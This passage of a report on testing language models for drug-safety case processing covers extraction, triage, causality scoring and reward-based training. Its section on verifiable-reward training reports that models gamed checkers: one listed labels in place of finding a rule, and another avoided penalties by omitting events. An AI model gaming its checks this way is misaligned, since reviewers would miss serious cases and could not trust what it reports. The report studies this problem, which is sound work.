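Forum posts resemble what an enquiries desk receives more closely than hospital notes do. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, Baroian (2025) tested models on CADEC, a public collection of posts in which patients describe their experience with medicines. The models had to mark drugs, adverse reactions, diseases, symptoms and findings. Fine-tuned GPT-4o did best. When Baroian gave GPT-4o a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, a short, simple prompt worked better than a long one full of instructions.

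That second result is a reason for caution about adding a rule to the prompt after each missed case. Rules can still help, as Ma and colleagues' did for all three of their models when any overlap counted as a find, so the effect has to be measured each time.

Fine-tuning on a public collection can also raise a score for reasons that don't matter to a safety department. If the people who labelled the posts always marked "bad headache" and never just "headache", a fine-tuned model learns to do the same and scores higher, although both phrases identify the same event. Reporting exact and overlapping matches separately, as Ma and colleagues do, makes this effect visible.

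Social media posts also contain slang and misspelt drug names. Kim and colleagues doubt that a model trained on data from one platform or vaccine campaign will transfer reliably to another. An e-mail to a company is usually tidier than a tweet, but the writer may be just as vague about what happened.

Coding has produced some of the best scores. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* cites a combination of BERT models that reached an F1 of about 0.99 when translating free-text reaction reports into standard symptom codes, and describes this as close to human performance. The result is older, and the task was narrower than coding in MedDRA, which has tens of thousands of terms at its lowest level. Average scores for coding also tend to depend on common reactions such as rash and itching, so this score is weak evidence of performance on rare reactions.

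### Scientific articles

Screening articles should be easier than reading e-mails, because authors who describe a harmed patient usually name the drug and the reaction. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (2026), Glaser, Raghu and colleagues tested a commercial model at the drug company GSK on 89 abstracts and their full articles, all of which a literature specialist had already assessed. The model had to determine whether each abstract contained a reportable adverse event or pregnancy information, determine whether the full article contained a potential safety signal, and summarise both texts.

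The article reports 100% accuracy on all three yes-or-no questions. But only 25 of the abstracts contained an adverse event, and finding all 25 shows with 95% confidence only that recall is above about 88%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 65% for the pregnancy question, based on seven articles, and 90% for signal detection, based on 29 articles of interest.

The article doesn't name the model, so nobody else can repeat the test. It also doesn't report whether the team finished its prompts before trying them on these 89 articles. If the prompts weren't finished by then, the 100% is probably too high.

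The model correctly summarised every abstract and 84 of the 89 full articles. The five failures came from complicated tables, which matters because reports of clinical trials usually list adverse events in tables. The model also received no images, so it could not have read any table published as an image.

GSK's model took 30 minutes to do work that the team estimated would take a person 890 minutes. Glaser and colleagues see an opportunity to move gradually away from full human review. The time saving is believable, but 25 positive abstracts are far too few to justify leaving abstracts unread. A company could use the model to set the order in which specialists read abstracts, and keep the specialists' decisions as labels for a larger test.

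Results were worse on a harder version of the task. The conference poster *From Text to Signal* (2026) reports that AI agents tagging the suspected drugs in articles reached an F1 of 80% on 50 held-out articles. Articles about several patients caused 82% of the failures, because the agents missed some pairings of patient and drug. If an article describes six patients who had seizures on the same drug and the software extracts only four, the company loses two case reports. The software would still be correct on a question like GSK's, which is only whether the text contains an adverse event.

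The agents also merged drugs given together into one entry, and left out suspected drugs when the article only implied that they caused the adverse event. All three models in the Chinese study failed on similarly tentative statements. The two studies differ in language, type of text and software, so this weakness is more likely to be general. Any test set for intake should include many tentative statements about a drug's role.

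Based on the few screening studies in their review, Kim and colleagues conclude that models can serve as a first filter when the aim is to miss as little as possible, with people removing the false alarms. Results varied considerably with the model and the prompt, so a score from one company's search is a poor predictor of how another's will perform.

### Company case intake

The closest published test to the work in the Brenavil inbox is a case-intake trial with GPT-4, which CIOMS presents as its first worked example. Software redacted personal details, GPT-4 filled in a template of predefined fields, and a final step matched its answers to the permitted values. Staff saw the pre-filled form next to a copy of the source with the key terms highlighted.

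*How LLMs Can Advance Safety Case Intake* (Roemming, Hauben and colleagues, 2025) appears to discuss the same trial. Roemming and Hauben were both on the CIOMS team that prepared the worked examples, so the CIOMS account is not an outside assessment.

CIOMS reports "match scores", which measure how well the model's fields agreed with the correct entries. The scores ranged from 85% to 100% for cases from clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for cases from patient support programmes, in which companies help people who take their medicines. Scores for literature cases ranged from 67% to 100%, but the sample was too small for statistics. CIOMS averaged the scores across the cases in each category, so the 60% probably means that at least one field, which CIOMS doesn't identify, was right only about three times in five.

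The other accuracy figure cited earlier is an average of 2.4 corrections among 69.4 data points per case. It does not show whether the model judged seriousness correctly. Over 100 cases, there would be 240 corrections among 6,940 data points. A model with that average could make all 240 mistakes in lot numbers and dates, or it could mark 30 serious cases as non-serious and make 210 smaller mistakes.

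There is no reason to expect errors to fall evenly across all the fields. A form's country field usually repeats something stated outright in the source, whereas seriousness may depend on working out what "kept in overnight" means. The error rate for seriousness could therefore differ from the roughly 3.5% that an even spread would give. A separate rate for seriousness would also need to distinguish missed serious cases from false alarms.

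The average has two further weaknesses. It counts the corrections people made, and people can correct only the errors they notice. It also counts the data points the model extracted. If the model overlooked a second adverse event, it would have left out the event's name, start date, outcome and seriousness. The 69.4 may not include these missing data points, so a form with fewer events could look more accurate.

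The trial measured processing time reasonably directly. CIOMS reports a saving of 39%, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies roughly 51 minutes by hand. Four experienced processors were randomly assigned to work with or without the pre-filled forms. With so few people, one unusually quick processor could account for much of the difference. Roemming and colleagues describe the gain as an estimate and say that it also draws on published literature.

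CIOMS doesn't report whether processors with pre-filled forms made more or fewer errors than those without them. That comparison would matter more to a safety department than the 20 minutes, because a person who starts from a form that looks complete may read the source less carefully. People checked every case, and the company had not yet put the system into routine use. The trial therefore supports letting a model draft forms for a person to check, but provides no evidence for letting it process cases alone.

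The company had source documents, model outputs and human corrections for every case, so it could have made a small table comparing the model's seriousness classifications with the correct ones with little extra work. The table would have shown how many serious cases the model missed. A company that runs a similar pilot should ask for this table before it starts.

### Summaries and narratives

Summaries are harder to score than fields because two good summaries can use different words. In 2024, FDA and its contractor Booz Allen Hamilton presented a poster on summarising reports from FAERS. They tested four small models and had 26 summaries by human reviewers for comparison, all from reviews of allergic reactions.

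In one report, a 60-year-old man's throat closed after an injection of tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, and he went to an emergency room. Google's Gemma 2B wrote in its summary that he was admitted to hospital. It also described the injection as his first dose, a detail not in the report. The summary scored 0.94 out of 1 against the human-written one on BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

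The invented admission is the opposite of the error in the Brenavil case, where a summary left out an overnight stay. Either error barely changes a similarity score, because a single phrase is only a small part of a summary.

The FDA team tried two ways to detect such errors automatically. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words showed no useful pattern, even for a completely invented answer. Comparing the facts in the summary with those in the original worked better and exposed the false admission, but the software that extracted the facts missed some key events. The team still had to check the summaries by hand.

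Gemma 2B is very small by late 2026 standards, and current models would probably make this mistake much less often. The lesson about scoring still applies. *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting* (2025) reports an average score of 7.5 out of 10 for narratives drafted from 30 published case reports on semaglutide, a related drug. That average could reflect slightly clumsy prose throughout, or good prose that omits a hospital stay in several cases. A count of omitted and invented facts, with those that affect seriousness listed separately, would be much more useful for a safety narrative.

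### Getting the same answer twice

Dietrich and Hollstein also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 return the same output for the same input. Neither model gave reproducible results, even though OpenAI had by then introduced features to make its output more consistent. Reproducibility was a practical concern for Dietrich, who works at Bayer, where software that supports regulated work has to be validated.

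One of those features, a seed, fixes the random numbers used to generate the output. Another, a "system fingerprint", is a code that identifies the configuration that produced an answer. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (2026) reports experiments in which the model gave different responses under the same fingerprint. A company therefore can't use the fingerprint as proof that the system it runs today is the one it tested.

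*A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* describes running one fixed version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same cancer reports, in April and May 2023, with the same prompt and randomness set to zero. The two runs agreed on 91.3% of the key details, such as tumour stage. The researchers considered the model stable overall, but a safety department might disagree, since a change in 8.7% of seriousness decisions would affect about 4,350 of the 50,000 reports in the running example.

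Output can differ between runs without being worse, as when one run returns "palpitations" and the next "heart palpitations". Both experiments also used models that are now obsolete. Their findings are a reason for a company to repeat the test on the system it plans to use, and to consider a model that it can host itself and keep unchanged. Dietrich and Hollstein saw a more modest role for GPT models, generating candidate labels that people check and then use to train a smaller model under the company's control.

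### Recall for serious and rare events

Ma and colleagues, Glaser and colleagues and the CIOMS account all report results without separating serious events from the rest, so readers can't tell how serious the missed cases were. Few studies classify seriousness. Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, in *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (2026), reviewed 33 papers on detecting adverse events and cited only three that sorted reports by seriousness.

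The nearest substitute is a study of one dangerous event, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Kim and colleagues describe a system built from small open models to detect it among hospital patients. Depending on the test conditions, the system found 87.5% to 100% of cases, and its specificity was 94.9% to 98.9%. The lowest detection rate would not meet the illustrative requirement's 99% minimum for designated serious events. The highest might, but the review gives no sample size.

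GSK's result on seven pregnancy articles is the only one reported separately for any of the other priority groups. Ma and colleagues took a useful step towards testing rare drugs by allowing each drug name to appear at most three times among the positive notes. This stopped common treatments from dominating the score. Chemotherapy alone had accounted for 775 mentions before the limit was applied. However, they reported one average for all the drugs, so performance on the rare ones remains unknown.

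Newer models may well do better. The most recent model in the Chinese study dates from March 2025, Baroian and the American preprint used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since. GPT-4o's 64% recall with a bare prompt is best read as a historical result. But testing a better model on the same notes, with the same lenient matching and no separate count of serious events, would still not give a safety department the figure it needs.

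Some researchers ask the model about each event in turn, so that they can easily calculate recall for each one instead of relying on an average. *irAE-GPT* (2026) gives GPT models a list of immune-related reactions to certain cancer drugs and requires a yes or no for every one. The study tried out its prompts on 30 patients because small changes in wording can alter the answers. This method suits a company's list of designated serious events, but it would not have helped with practolol, because no one could have known to list the syndrome it caused.

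## What evaluations of triage and causality assessment have found

Once a company has extracted the details of a case, it must decide whether the case is serious, how soon someone should read it, and how likely the drug is to have caused the event. The answers can differ, though people easily lump these decisions together. If a cancer patient is hospitalized with a low white cell count after chemotherapy, the case is serious and the drug probably caused it, but the reaction is so well known that a safety physician would learn little by reading the report early. An itchy rash in a patient taking Brenavil isn't serious, but someone should read the report soon if the drug is new and nobody has reported a rash before.

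### Finding the serious cases

Few studies count the serious cases a model misses. The most useful comes from the Swedish Medical Products Agency. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* (2023), Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues trained a Swedish version of BERT to recognise serious reports from the sender's own words and the listed reactions. The agency reads reports marked as serious first, so a serious report that the sender failed to mark waits in the slower queue.

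The team developed the model on 14,985 reports from 2017 to 2020. They then froze it and tested it on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. The model found 65.8% of the 1,170 serious reports and missed about 400. On a separate set of 200 reports, two experienced assessors did the same task with the same information.

| | Serious reports found, out of 93 | False alarms, out of 107 |
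|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 72 | 23 |
| Assessor 2 | 69 | 16 |
| BERT model | 61 | 11 |

The article describes this as close to human-level performance, which is fair for accuracy (78.5% for the model, 78% and 80% for the assessors). But the model missed 32 serious reports, while the assessors missed 21 and 24. It raised fewer false alarms than they did, so lowering its threshold for flagging a report as serious might close some of the gap. The gain could be small, because the BERT models tended to give probabilities near 0 or 1 even when they were wrong.

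The true recall is probably higher than 65.8%. The Swedish agency never downgrades a report that the sender marked as serious, even if nothing in the text supports that rating, so some of the 400 were impossible to identify from the text alone. The team also deleted every digit to protect patients' identities, which removed laboratory values and lengths of stay.

The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a separate recall figure for reports that assessors later upgraded to serious, which are the kind the tool is meant to find. The article's test combines them with reports that senders had already marked as serious.

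Simpler programs did worse, with recall of 54% to 62% on the 2021 reports. A current generative model may do much better, but privacy rules can make it hard to test one. The Swedish agency, for example, could not send its reports to outside servers. *PSEBench* (2026) is a newer test set for hospital safety that draws on Minnesota's rules for 29 reportable events and on published incident reports. Those rules cover events such as surgery on the wrong body part, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model can assess a report of an overnight hospital stay after a migraine tablet.

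### Choosing what people read

The Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, Lareb, still finds most of its signals through assessors who read individual reports and discuss them at a weekly meeting. To limit the reading, staff first sort the reports into "cases", which get a clinical review, and "non-cases", which can go straight into the database.

Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, trained a program to reproduce this sorting using 49,928 reports, 36.5% of which were cases. The program is a set of decision trees rather than a language model, so it serves as a baseline for newer systems. It uses 175 features, including the drug, the patient's age, 33 words that experts chose and the length of the free text. Its area under the curve is 0.921, which means it ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case about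 92% of the time.

The article also reports 86.4% recall, 89.3% precision and 84.8% accuracy. That recall and precision imply a number of errors equal to 24% of the target group. Since errors made up 15.2% of all reports, the target group must have been about 63.5% of all reports, which is the share of non-cases. The published recall therefore seems to measure how well the program recognises reports that nobody needs to review. By the same arithmetic, the program found about 82% of the reports that did need review and missed roughly 1,000 of the 5,602 in the test set.

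Performance on newly arrived reports could be lower still. Text length was one of the program's most important features, but Lareb adds follow-up information to the same text field and asks for it more often when a case looks interesting. The program could therefore learn from text that existed only because an assessor had already noticed the report. The drug's name was also an important feature, but it is little help when the product is new.

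Lieber and colleagues intend the program to rank reports, and they say assessors must still review them. But they suggest that if the number of reports increases and staffing doesn't, assessors could read only those with very high probabilities. The threshold would then depend on the number of staff, and reports ranked below it would get no clinical review.

### Two scales for judging causality

Assessors commonly use one of two scales to judge whether a drug caused an event. One of these, the World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system, has six categories.

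| Category | What the assessor needs to see |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, the event eased when the patient stopped the drug, nothing else explains it, and it usually came back when the patient took the drug again |
| Probable or likely | The timing fits, the event eased after stopping, and another cause is unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
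| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data and expects to get it |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supply more |

The Naranjo scale replaces this overall judgment with ten questions and a total score. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction to the drug, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. The last column shows the scores for the palpitations of Helen Marsh's mother, based only on the e-mail and assuming that nobody has linked palpitations to Brenavil before.

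| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | Score here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports link the drug to the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did it ease when the patient stopped, or after an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
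| 6. Did it appear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find toxic levels of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 3, which rates as "possible". If a hospital letter ruled out other causes and the heart tracing showed an abnormal rhythm, questions 5 and 10 would add three points and raise the rating to "probable". A known reaction with all the usual evidence reaches only 7 unless the patient took the drug again or the record contains rarer evidence, such as a blood level.

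### The 2026 test on FDA cases

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of language models on the WHO-UMC categories. The study gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 55 FDA reports, most of which listed several drugs. This required 337 judgments, one for each drug in each report. Three experts independently made the same judgments, and their majority view became the reference. The study used six prompting methods, including a plain instruction, step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, and reasoning several times and taking the most common answer.

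Gemini 2.5 Flash with the last of these methods matched the reference in 80.4% of judgments. Part of that would happen by luck, because both the model and the experts answered "unlikely" about 60% of the time. The formula for Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side used each category, chance alone would produce about 45% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.804 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454), or about 0.64. The best kappa was 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.44 for GPT-5.4 mini. The prompting method made only a modest difference for the two Gemini models.

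Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.82 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring category. Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, was 0.762 for the three experts and between 0.730 and 0.915 for five runs of the same model. The expert and model results are not comparable evidence of quality, since a program that always answers "unlikely" would agree with itself perfectly.

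The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differ greatly by category.

| Experts' category | Judgments | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92.0% | 69.7% |
| Probable or likely | 87 | 79.1% | 79.6% |
| Possible | 39 | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| Unassessable | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 92% recall for "certain" is based on only five drug-event pairs. The team ran each pair five times, and the model was right in 23 of the 25 runs. Even a perfect result on five pairs would show, with 95% confidence, only that recall is above 55%.

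These pairs were also easy to recognise. The original random sample of 50 reports contained no "certain" pairs, so Ha and colleagues searched for reports with a positive rechallenge, meaning that the event recurred when the patient took the drug again. Only 0.4% of the year's reports had one. FDA's database has a field for this, which the team included in the text given to the models. A one-line rule that checks for a positive rechallenge might have found the same five. In an e-mail, the model would have to infer the rechallenge from a sentence such as "she tried them again at Easter and it was just the same".

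Precision is also a concern. Across the five runs, the model answered "certain" 33 times and was wrong ten times. If the same error rates held for 100,000 pairs of which 400 were truly certain, the model would find 368 of them and wrongly label about 600 others "certain". That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the article doesn't report where the ten errors occurred, and they could all concern other drugs in the five added reports.

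The weakest category, "possible", matters more for routine work. When the experts answered "possible", the model answered "unlikely" 40.5% of the time and "probable" 31.8%. Results on ordinary reports would probably be worse, because the team accepted only reports with full start and end dates for every drug, which made them better documented than most, and the models read summaries of database fields instead of raw narratives.

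### High agreement on questions nobody can answer

Four other studies of causality share a senior researcher, Maurizio Sessa of the University of Copenhagen, so they are closer to one research programme than to four independent tests. The earliest, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 150 US reports of inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining after COVID-19 vaccination. The models had to follow WHO's algorithm for vaccines, a branching list of questions separate from the WHO-UMC scale.

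GPT-3.5 agreed with the human expert 71% of the time, and Gemini 53%. However, GPT-3.5 followed the whole algorithm correctly in only 34% of cases, and Gemini in 7%. The second pair of figures is much lower because one wrong answer can send the rest of the assessment down the wrong branch. For example, a model that wrongly finds strong evidence of another cause must stop there and rule out the vaccine. Both models are now obsolete, but a newer model could still answer most questions correctly and get the case wrong.

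The choice of scale can matter more than the model. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested small open models trained on medical text. The best one matched the experts' final category in 63.3% of 150 reports with the Naranjo scale, and in 23.3% with the vaccine algorithm. A model can match a Naranjo category with the wrong total, since "possible" covers four different totals, and this model matched the exact total in only 36 reports. The models also tended to give firm answers where the experts had written "unknown".

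Missing information inflates agreement on the Naranjo scale. Safety reports rarely mention placebos, drug levels, dose changes or earlier reactions, so the correct score for several questions is almost always 0. A program that answered "unknown" to everything would get almost all of those questions right without reading the report.

Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* that GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on more than 98% of answers to five of the ten questions. Over 723 reports, its average total was 2.88, close to the experts' 2.51, but its totals for individual reports were almost unrelated to theirs, with a correlation of 0.08.

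The same study tried to improve GPT-5.2 by tuning its temperature, which controls how random the output is. To guide the search, the researchers scored each question by measuring how similar the model's reasoning was to the expert's, subtracting 1 if their answers differed, and multiplying the result by how much the experts' answers varied across reports. This multiplication sensibly excludes questions that always get a 0.

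With this score as the guide, agreement on the final category rose from 45% to 72% on 100 reports. A company can't count on the same gain, because the score needs an expert's answers for each report and a new report has none. It is also unclear whether temperature caused the improvement. For 45 of the 100 reports, the search used a temperature near 0, which was already the starting point, and the study found no overall link between temperature and agreement. With another score the team designed for the same purpose, agreement reached 64%.

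### A system of several agents

The newest of the Copenhagen systems, described in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), splits the work among four AI agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one classifies events as observable signs or subjective symptoms, and one weighs the clinical evidence. The researchers tested the system on 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports, and they report 79.4% agreement with experts on the final Naranjo category, with a kappa of 0.587.

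A junior assessor assigned the scores after reading the agents' output. A junior assessor, apparently the same one, had also drafted the reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect one person repeating their earlier decisions. One patient's report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, so it carries far more weight than any other patient's.

Kappa is needed because raw agreement can be high by chance. On timing (question 2), agreement was 96.8% but kappa was only 0.49, because both sets of scores were nearly all 0 and chance alone would produce about 94% agreement. On other possible causes (question 5), agreement was 85.4% and kappa was 0.27. This question requires the most medical judgment, and a wrong answer can change the total score by three points.

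The system can also look up how experts scored similar cases. In a subset of 60 pairs, the lookup raised agreement with the experts on objective evidence (question 10) from 18% to 100%. But Lopez and colleagues had chosen those pairs because the system's scores without the lookup differed from the experts', and the library contained expert scores for other reports in the same test. They acknowledge both limits and recommend using the system to support an expert. The system has not been tested on a "definite" case, since the experts found none.

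### When the experts disagree

All these studies use expert opinion as the reference. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the narrower question of which drug in a report is the main suspect. Laboratory tests cannot settle most of these cases, so a model's score depends on which experts judged them and what those experts had agreed beforehand.

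Experts who have not worked together can agree barely more often than chance would predict. In a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues, cited in Heckmann and colleagues' work on temperature, five senior specialists judged 31 drug-event pairs with a kappa of 0.05. By contrast, the two assessors in the study of biomedical models gave identical answers to every question on all 150 reports, which seems more likely to reflect shared conventions than 150 easy cases.

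Ha and colleagues describe how such conventions form. Their three experts had a kappa below 0.50 on a first set of practice cases, discussed their differences, and then reached 0.64 on a second set and 0.762 in the main test. Discussing differences is good practice because a reference standard that varies with the assessor is of little use. But the higher agreement doesn't prove that the experts' judgments about the drugs became more accurate.

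A model can do poorly simply because it doesn't know the experts' scoring conventions. In the temperature study, the experts scored the timing question 0 in 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often gave 2 points, inferring from context that the event had followed the drug. The experts' rule is stricter, but the model's inference is often reasonable, since people seldom suspect a drug of causing something that happened before they took it. GPT-5.2 was stricter about objective evidence, giving 0 in 247 reports where the experts gave a point. A company could remove many such disagreements by writing its rules into the prompt, but agreement would rise even if the model understood the cases no better.

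Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of a model's accuracy when the experts are wrong, as some were about cisapride's effect on heart rhythm. A model that matched those experts perfectly would have rated reports of that reaction "unlikely". The Naranjo scale has a similar bias toward known reactions, because its first question gives them a point.

### Using these judgments to decide who reads what

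One reason to let models do preliminary triage is that FDA receives too many reports for people to study each one closely. Even when people did all the sorting, Lareb stored many reports without clinical review. A model that sorts as well as people do would save time without missing more cases, and it could get an urgent report to a physician on the day it arrives.

Ha and colleagues propose using models for the first sort, with experts carefully reviewing whatever the model calls "possible". Their own results are evidence against that rule. Over five runs, the model gave 195 answers for the 39 pairs that experts had rated "possible", and only 54 of those answers were "possible". In the other 141 cases, the pair would have skipped careful review. If a company also set aside everything the model called "unlikely", it would miss about 17% of the pairs that experts considered at least possible.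 Kim and colleagues found little robust evidence on causality assessment from real-world use.

A causality rating is a particularly poor reason to leave a report unread. Unprompted reports are reportable in the US whatever their rating, and signal detection depends on collecting weak suspicions until they form a pattern. Four reports of palpitations on Brenavil might each be rated "unlikely" because the patients were elderly and took other medicines, but someone who saw all four together might reach a different view.

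Ranking keeps every report in the queue, but it is safer than filtering only if people reach the end. Suppose 120 reports arrive each working day and the team can read 100. After 20 working days, 400 reports are unread, and if the team always starts at the top of the ranking, they are the 400 that the model rated lowest. A deadline for reading each report prevents this, but the company needs enough staff to meet it.

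The evidence best supports using a model only to move reports up the queue, never to move them down or remove them. Bergman and colleagues want to use their model this way. If it finds two thirds of the serious reports that senders forgot to mark as serious, assessors see those sooner and the remaining third wait as they would have without the model, though false alarms delay other reports a little. If a company used the same model to close reports that look non-serious, the third it missed would never reach an assessor.

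## Errors that training on checkable answers leaves in place

A vendor whose model misses a third of the serious reports may offer to train it further. Most recent gains in mathematics and programming came from verifiable-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if it passes. A program can check only some of what makes a case report correct. Errors it can't detect may remain after training, and some may become more common.

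### How the training works

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty checkers and describe the usual procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A program compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
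4. The training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is whether Helen Marsh's e-mail describes a serious case. The correct answer is yes, and two of the eight answers are yes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. After many such training steps, the model answers yes more often.

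Training acts on the whole answer, including the reasoning before the verdict. If one of the two correct answers called the case serious because the patient is 71, training reinforces that reasoning too, even though age is not a seriousness criterion. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which the models were supposed to find a general rule, but the program checked only their final labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed labels instead of finding a rule.

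*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that training on checkable answers makes a model more likely to produce a rewarded answer than the starting model was. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any right-or-wrong reward, so wrong answers that pass the check also become more common.

The general model a company rents has probably already been trained on checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. A vendor may also apply this training to case reports, and most of the problems below concern that use.

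### What a program can check in a case report

Some checks need no reference answer. A program can confirm that a form has all its required fields, that a code exists in the current version of MedDRA, that a quoted phrase appears in the message and that no date is impossible. Other checks compare the output with a reference answer from a person or another program, such as the right code or the date meant by "last Tuesday", so they are only as reliable as that answer.

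Neither kind of check can find an event that the annotator also missed. A simple program also can't establish that a narrative is faithful to the message or that a causality judgment is justified, and a reaction that nobody has described before has no reference answer. The table lists six errors that can therefore remain after training. The last column separates researchers' measurements from inferences.

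| Error | Example in a Brenavil case | Why the reward may not correct it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The overnight stay is missing | Nobody labelled it, or every sampled answer misses it | Measured in event extraction, but not for serious events separately |
| Softened seriousness | "Kept in overnight" becomes "attended hospital" | The detail counts no more than any other | Inference |
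| Lost negation | "They ruled out a heart attack" becomes *Myocardial infarction* | The words "heart attack" do appear in the message | Inference, with related errors measured in radiology reports |
| Wrong drug blamed | The record blames ibuprofen, which the patient also took | The check compares drugs and events as separate lists | Weak linking measured, wrong drugs not counted separately |
| Rare term replaced by a common one | A seizure becomes *Dizziness* | The commonest code earns the most when the text is vague | Inference for codes |
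| Unsupported certainty | "Could it be the tablets?" becomes "caused by Brenavil" | A guess can earn a reward and "unclear" can't | Measured on general questions |

The closest published experiment to case processing is *EAGER* by Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026). They trained a model to extract events from seven collections of text, one of which, PHEE, contains annotated sentences about drug reactions from medical publications. Their first reward covered only valid format and agreement with the reference. They then added rewards for copying words that occur in the text, covering all the reference events, adding no extra events and marking phrases precisely.

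On PHEE, the average F1 rose from 53.7% with the basic reward to 60.4% with the full reward. The model trained with the full reward scored 68.7% for finding and classifying events, but only 44.7% when each detail also had to have the right role and belong to the right event. Errors such as blaming the wrong drug lower the second score. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness across their review, where models were consistently better at finding drugs and events than at judging whether a drug caused an event.

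The rewards also changed the kind of error the model made. Across the seven collections, the full set of rewards removed about 6,600 errors overall, mostly details that didn't belong, but missing details rose by 956. Every version of the reward that Adjali and colleagues tried increased missing details, and adding only the reward for words that occur in the text increased them most, by 2,422. This is plausible because a model can avoid unsupported details by reporting fewer details. The change is a poor trade for a safety department, because a reviewer can strike out an extra event but may never learn that one is missing.

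### Rare cases give the training little to work with

Hidden serious cases make up 2% of the reports in the running example. If each correct decision earns 1 point, the average reward equals the accuracy, so a developer who picked the system with the higher reward would choose a program that never flags a report (0.98) over the vendor's model (0.95).

The same imbalance also affects training. If the model can't yet distinguish a hidden serious case from a harmless message, 49 groups of answers train it towards "non-serious" for every one that trains it towards "serious".

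Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *ChestPheNoT*, when they trained small models to extract findings from radiology reports. Their reward gave some credit for valid format, which an empty list has, so they added a rule that an empty list earns nothing if the reference contains a finding. That rule would help less in an inbox where one message in a hundred describes an adverse event, because an empty list would be correct and earn full credit for the other 99.

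Increasing the reward for finding a serious case can leave training unchanged under the standard procedure, because all eight answers in a group concern the same report. If a correct "serious" earns 49 points instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation also become 49 times larger, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. For the larger reward to have an effect, a developer has to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, or divide by the spread across many reports. Showing the model serious cases more often also works. A buyer who hears that a vendor "weights serious cases heavily" should ask which of these methods the vendor used.

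The problem is harder when all eight answers are wrong, because every reward and every advantage is then 0 and the model learns nothing from the report. The table shows how often a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers.

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of eight with something to learn |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 98% | 15% |

If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, the model would need to produce 149 answers instead of eight for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the 50 serious cases that the vendor's model still misses are all this difficult, one pass through the year's 50,000 reports would give about seven groups from which the model could learn to find them. Larger penalties don't help when all eight answers are wrong, because equal penalties cancel out just as equal zeros do. Some training programs discard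 such groups to save computing time, which unintentionally removes the hardest reports from training.

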